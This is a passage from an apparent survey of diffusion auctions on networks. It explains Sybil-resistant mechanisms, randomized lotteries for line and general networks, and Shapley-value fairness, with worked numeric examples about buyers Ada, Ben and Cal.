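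Excluding every buyer who might be invented doesn't work, because it gives buyers a new reason to hide neighbours. In one example, a buyer would pay 9 for the item because of a rival's bid. If the buyer doesn't invite that rival, the rival has only one route left to the seller. The auction then excludes the rival as a possible invention, and the buyer pays 7.

Their Sybil tax mechanism keeps bidders who might be fake in the auction and taxes the resale profits instead. The item passes from person to person towards the highest bidder, as in the information diffusion mechanism. Each intermediary can earn only from bids by people whom that intermediary certainly didn't invent, and the seller keeps the rest. In an example with three intermediaries, the winner pays 29 and the seller keeps all of it. Unless the seller has outside information about who is genuine, the intermediaries never earn anything,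 so they are indifferent to inviting others, like Ada in the designs by Jia and colleagues.

A second version, the Sybil cluster mechanism, randomly credits some genuine newcomers to particular intermediaries. In the same example, two of the intermediaries earn 2 and 5, and the seller keeps 22. Neither version is private, because the winner pays exactly what somebody else bid. Chen, Deng and colleagues also prove that any auction of this kind that uses no lottery and never loses the seller money achieves almost none of the possible welfare in the worst case.

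In their work on minimum prices for diffusion auctions, Huang and colleagues note that invented bids don't change the seller's revenue under the information diffusion mechanism but reduce it under several of its successors.

### Recent lotteries for networks

Zhang and colleagues (2026) use randomness to get around the worst-case result. In their lottery for a line of buyers, a later buyer can win only by outbidding everyone earlier. They extend it to general networks by putting the buyers in a random order, with those closer to the seller first, and treating that order as the line. The first buyer still receives what a later winner pays, but now owes the seller half the square of the highest bid the seller could have attracted without that buyer, with values scaled from 0 to 1.

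Dividing the values in the sale to Ada, Ben and Cal by 20 puts them on this scale. Ada comes first half the time and Ben the other half, and Cal is always last. On the original scale, expected welfare is 9.40 and the seller's revenue is 3.05, compared with 9.54 and 2.55 in the recursive design. Invented neighbours don't help Ada, because they come after her in the order and can't push a rival back.

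The difference is much larger when the buyers form a line. In the earlier line of four, where this lottery's expected welfare is 0.72, the recursive design always gives the item to the first buyer, for a welfare of 0.2, and the layered design with a = 2 reaches 0.24 without using the bids. Zhang and colleagues prove that their expected welfare is always at least half the square of the highest value. On a line, the recursive design produces no welfare if the first buyer values the item at 0, although Zhang and colleagues class the auctions by Jia and colleagues as always producing some welfare, with no constant lower bound.

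The lottery still isn't differentially private. Privacy would require giving every buyer some chance of winning, whatever the bid, but invented buyers would then have a chance too, which is how Ada profits in the private designs.

Zhang and colleagues also adapt the lottery to deter groups of connected buyers from acting together, though this lowers revenue. Neither design by Jia and colleagues has this protection. Repeating the lottery to sell several identical items gives buyers a reason to lie. In an example with two items, a buyer who values an item at 1 raises their expected payoff from 0.75 to 0.97 by bidding 0.5, because the lower bid makes them more likely to lose the first round and take part in the second. Zhang and colleagues instead divide the buyers into one line per item and run the lottery on each line.

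Other work from 2026 tries to give buyers like Ada a positive reward. The Shapley value, a standard measure of a fair reward, is a person's average contribution to the total over all the orders in which people could join. If the total is the highest value the seller can reach, Ada's fair share is 4 when Cal stays away and 5.33 when she brings him in. Her payoff in the recursive design is 2.85 in both cases. In *Fair Diffusion Auctions*, Gu, Ge and colleagues (2026) present the first truthful diffusion auction that approximates this standard, to a factor of 1/(k + 1) when the seller has k identical items, or one half for a single item. They explain that exact fairness is difficult because a buyer's fair share depends on that buyer's own value, which gives the buyer a reason to misstate it.
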